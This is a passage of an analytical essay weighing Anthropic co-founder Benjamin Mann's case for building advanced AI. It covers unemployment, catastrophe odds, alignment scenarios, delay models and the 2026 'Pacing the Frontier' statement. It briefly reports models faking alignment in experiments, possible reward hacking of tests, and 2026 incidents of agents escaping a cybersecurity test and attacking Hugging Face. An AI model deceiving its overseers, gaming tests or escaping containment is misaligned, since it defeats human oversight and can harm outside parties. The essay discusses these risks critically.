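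She also argues that the jobs exposed to AI employ too few of America's 170 million workers for mass unemployment to follow. Amodei's 20% unemployment would mean about 34 million people out of work. Even at the start of the pandemic, only 22.5 million people lost their jobs, and the labour market recovered in about three years, helped by government payments that kept people spending.

The pandemic is an imperfect precedent, because restaurants and hotels reopened and hired people to do the same work as before. People displaced by AI would have to find different work. Earlier generations managed this because each new machine could do only a few things. Edwards's case is therefore strong as long as people can do plenty that AI can't, which may be true for decades. It is much weaker in the world Mann expects, where AI outdoes experts at nearly everything and robots handle physical work. Edwards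 accepts that a permanent idle class is possible, but says a lot would have to go wrong first.

She opposes a basic income too, because giving people money doesn't fix a shortage of childcare or a broken healthcare system. She would rather extend unemployment benefits, which run out after six months in most states, and pay people to move to where the jobs are. She would also raise corporate and estate taxes and strengthen unions. The taxes could still raise money in Mann's world of abundance, since profits and inheritances would remain after most wages disappeared. Unions would lose much of their power, because a strike only works if the employer needs the workers back.

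## Weighing the benefits against the risk of catastrophe

Mann thinks AI is "overwhelmingly likely to go well", but in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann* he put the chance of an existential or extremely bad outcome between 0 and 10%. An existential outcome would be human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He said he couldn't be more precise because even trained forecasters struggle to estimate chances below 10% and there have been very few comparable technologies.

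He never set out his reasons for building AI despite this risk as a single argument, but his remarks add up to one:

- A good outcome is much likelier than a bad one, and its benefits would be enormous.
- The chance of an existential or extremely bad outcome is between 0 and 10%.
- Once superintelligence exists, it will probably be too late to align it.
- Alignment is probably neither easy nor impossible, so the outcome depends on what developers do.
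- Safety research needs the most capable models, as well as revenue to pay for it and influence over governments and other companies.

The size of the risk, the lack of a second chance and the difficulty of alignment are good reasons to start safety work early. But someone could accept all of them and conclude that every company should stop building more capable AI until that work is done. The case for Anthropic to keep building also requires believing that safety research depends on building such AI, or that the benefits are worth the risk.

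Mann compares the danger to a flight with a 1% chance of killing you. Most people would hesitate to board because the outcome is so bad. The comparison works well as an argument for safety work, which is how he uses it. But it doesn't help the case for building, because a passenger who heard those odds would stay home or wait for a safer plane.

He also estimated in 2025 that the industry was investing about $300 billion a year while perhaps fewer than a thousand people worldwide worked on safety. If that estimate was right, each additional researcher could make a real difference.

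### The three scenarios

Mann takes his view of how hard alignment is from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which describes three scenarios.

| Scenario | How hard it is to make advanced AI safe | What Anthropic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are largely sufficient | Speed up beneficial uses and help with misuse, job losses and shifts in power |
| Intermediate | Catastrophe is possible, but enough research can prevent it | Find safe training methods and spread them |
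| Pessimistic | Nobody can control a system much more capable than people | Gather the evidence and persuade the world to stop |

Mann thinks the intermediate scenario is the most likely. He argues against the optimistic scenario by citing laboratory experiments in which models appeared to be aligned while pursuing some other goal, and against the pessimistic one by saying that Anthropic's alignment techniques seem to be working.

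His evidence against the optimistic scenario is stronger. Even a few failures show that today's techniques aren't fully reliable, although the experiments use artificial situations and may exaggerate how often models would misbehave in ordinary use. Success with today's models is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists, and says it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it has sufficient evidence that it isn't.

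Mann's 10% ceiling is also hard to reconcile with his view of the scenarios. Suppose he gives the pessimistic scenario a 5% chance, the intermediate one 75% and the optimistic one 20%, and that developers would go ahead in all three. The pessimistic scenario alone would contribute 5 percentage points of risk. To keep the total at 10%, developers would have to fail in no more than one in 15 intermediate cases. Yet Mann says the intermediate scenario will not go well if companies simply do what makes the most money. He must therefore be quite confident that they will do better than that, or think that most failures would not be extreme. He leaves the second possibility open.

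### Why Anthropic works at the frontier

Anthropic argues that safety researchers need frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge which is right. Mann says his group tried debate at OpenAI and made no progress because the models were too weak, but that it was working by 2025.

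This is good evidence that safety research needs capable models, but it doesn't show that safety researchers must build the most capable ones themselves. They could study another company's models, if it gave them enough access, or work slightly behind the leaders. In 2023 Anthropic said it was worried about falling "far behind the frontier". It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research before releasing anything. By 2025 Mann was saying that Anthropic could "really win" by being on the cutting edge, which is a commercial reason to lead rather than a research one.

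Mann answers that research also needs money and influence, which come from products people use worldwide. He says policymakers trust Anthropic because it has been frank about its models' dangers, including in testimony to Congress about biological weapons. He also says that safety and commercial success help each other. For example, users loved Claude 3 Opus's character, which came out of alignment research. But the market rewards only the kinds of safety that customers notice, and customers might love working with a model that was hiding its goals until it became powerful.

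He also argues that developers should have the best models so they can test them in laboratories, "where it's safe". Events in 2026 weakened this claim. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported that internal models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped. Frontier research can still be worth doing, but the risks it creates offset some of the reduction in risk it is supposed to bring.

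### When a delay would pay

The interview's only argument for speed is a line of Mann's that the host read back to him: "the sooner it goes well, the better". The host gave no source, so the wording may be a paraphrase. The argument applies only if AI goes well, and it doesn't support going faster when speed makes that less likely. The remark just before the line, about humanity's last invention, is an old idea. World of Weird Things' *the last invention we would ever need…* (2010) credits it to Bostrom, but the mathematician I. J. Good had published it in 1965.

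A simple calculation, which is not Mann's, illustrates the choice between building superintelligence now and waiting a year. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if developers build now, q the chance if they wait, and c the share of the benefits lost by waiting. If catastrophe has a value of zero, the expected value of building now is (1 − p) times the full benefits, and the expected value of waiting is (1 − q)(1 − c) times the full benefits. Waiting is better if c is less than (p − q) / (1 − q).

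| Chance of catastrophe now | Chance after a year's delay | Waiting pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 1.04% of the benefits |
| 10% | 5% | 5.3% of the benefits |

The loss from a year's delay depends on how one counts the benefits. If they would last a thousand years at a steady level, a one-year delay loses 0.1% of them, so waiting is easily worthwhile in both cases. If people discount the future by 3% a year, the delay reduces the value of the benefits by about 3%, and waiting is worthwhile only in the second case.

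Another way to weigh the benefits against the risk is to count deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, roughly 0.76% of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would end all death immediately, waiting a year to cut the risk from 5% to 4% would save more lives on average than would be lost during the delay. The lives saved and lost would be equal if the risk fell by only about 0.7 percentage points.

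Whether to delay depends less on the level of risk than on how quickly waiting would reduce it, and Mann gave no estimate of that. Waiting could even increase the risk if only the most careful companies did it, because less careful ones could then build superintelligence first. A delay by every company is therefore much easier to defend than one by Anthropic alone.

### Jones on growth and Bostrom on timing

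In *The AI Dilemma*, Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) studies a similar choice, asking when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his basic model, as explained in notes on his talk from the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023), a planner decides how many years to use AI. Each year of use raises consumption but adds to the chance of extinction. The planner maximises the probability of survival multiplied by the wellbeing people get from consumption.

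Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year, carries a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and starts in a world where people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI adds a tenth of a year's consumption and risks a hundredth of the value of life. The planner should therefore stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. Life reaches that value as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more.

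The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra goods lose their value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the planner uses AI for 40 years and accepts a total extinction risk of 33%. If wellbeing approaches a ceiling (a relative risk aversion of 2), the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Mann's upper figure of 10% would be acceptable in the first case but is more than twice what the planner would accept in the second.

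If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should tolerate much more risk, since rich people value staying alive above all else. Mann's medical hopes therefore do more to justify the gamble than almost-free labour does. But the basic model assumes that AI never gets safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended it to include pauses that make AI safer, and announced a correction in August 2025 because a coding error had hidden some cases in which pausing was the best choice.

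Bostrom, whose book first alarmed Mann, now makes a stronger case for building than Mann does. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The analogy fits the case for building better than Mann's aeroplane does, because the patient is in danger with or without the operation.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice is between building it now and never building it, building raises life expectancy as long as the risk of everyone dying is below 97%. That limit depends on the size of the gain in lifespan, and would fall to 33% if people gained only 20 years.

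Once Bostrom allows for delay, he finds that launching immediately is usually best when the initial risk is low, and that waiting at most a few years is best in most other cases. His model uses a constant death rate. For a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, that rate is 2.5% a year, more than three times the actual figure, so the model overstates the harm of waiting in the first years. He generally favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, but warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

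The paper also counts only people who already exist. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could be justified if they reduced existential risk, because so many future lives are at stake. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom wrote that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people. Mann speaks of "the whole future of humanity", so he can't rely on the paper's result without leaving out much of what he cares about.

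### Objections to building

A range from zero to 10% covers very different situations, from no existential risk at all to a chance of extinction that would mean an average loss of about 820 million of the people now alive. Mann can reply that safety work is worthwhile unless the risk is at or near zero. That reply doesn't work for building, because the decision to build could easily depend on whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

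Some experts also think his range is too low. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in *My views on "doom"* (2023), more than twice the top of Mann's range. Some of the success Mann sees in alignment could also be an illusion. If training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, they may learn to game the tests, which would make them look better aligned than they are.

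Mann recommends *Replacing Guilt*, by Nate Soares of MIRI, for its advice on coping with weighty work, but Soares disagrees with him about whether anyone should be building superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They oppose building them now because they think a rush would destroy the benefits too. In Mann's terms, they believe the world is in or near the pessimistic scenario, and he agrees that the right response in that scenario is to slow down. Their disagreement with him is mostly about how much the behaviour of today's models reveals about much stronger ones.

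Another objection is that Anthropic speeds up the race by competing in it. Matuschak complains in *Anthropic*, a set of notes on "Core Views", that the company doesn't explain how its actions will affect other laboratories. If Anthropic's competition brings superintelligence a year closer, its safety work has to reduce the risk by more than that lost year would have. Anthropic admits the trade-off and says it would prefer a slower transition but must prepare for the outcomes it expects.

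Anthropic's defenders can argue that a company that stops building while others continue may lose its influence without making anyone safer. That may well be true, but the same argument could justify building at almost any level of danger, as long as a less careful rival was building too.

The people at risk also haven't agreed to it, whereas an airline passenger chooses to board and a heart patient chooses surgery. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström, who is 58, finds accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65, though someone his age might be expected to welcome Bostrom's promise of a longer life. One reply is that people who will die of curable diseases haven't agreed to a delay either. Both complaints suggest that the public should have a say in the decision. Mann says a small group in San Francisco shouldn't choose an AI's values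 by itself, and it's hard to see why the decision to build superintelligence should need less public involvement.

Finally, Anthropic's staff stand to gain financially. Matuschak argues that the founders, funders and employees all face enormous incentives to speed up, and that a company promising to resist them needs to explain how. Mann says colleagues turned down huge offers from Meta because they cared more about the future of humanity. This is some evidence of sincerity, but employees with shares in Anthropic could also become very rich by staying. Mann also says the company held back a consumer version of its computer-using agent because it couldn't make the product safe enough, which is better evidence. But he calls this a "tiny example", and giving up the lead would be much harder.

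### Pacing the Frontier

Mann returned to the question of speed when he signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. A copy of the list from that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Mann is fourteenth, listed as a co-founder of Anthropic. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* also names him.

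The signatories of the letter thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* ask the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask for a pause, but they say society may need the option to buy time, and that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

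The statement goes somewhat further than Mann did in 2025, when he discussed slowing down only as a response to the pessimistic scenario, after Anthropic had shown that alignment was impossible. It treats extra time as potentially useful even while nobody knows how hard alignment is, which makes sense in the intermediate scenario, where a year of research could reduce the risk. But it doesn't contradict his case for building, because Anthropic can sign it and continue at full speed until the tools exist and governments agree to use them.

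Some of Mann's colleagues at Anthropic were blunter. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months and will eventually meet problems that need more time. Jeremy Hadfield said the pace puts pressure on laboratories to cut corners on safety. Hadfield's comment undercuts Mann's claim that safety and commercial progress help each other.

The list partly supports Mann's argument about influence. Anthropic employees made up 533 of the signatories, or 47%, and a petition from people who build frontier models probably gets more attention in Washington than one from outsiders. But OpenAI, which Mann left over safety, was using its position in much the same way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the petition's wording and that Altman had discussed the need to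 slow development with White House officials.

In September the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws put the demand to the companies in a letter, writing that coordinated efforts to pace development are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, had similarly said when he signed in July that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.
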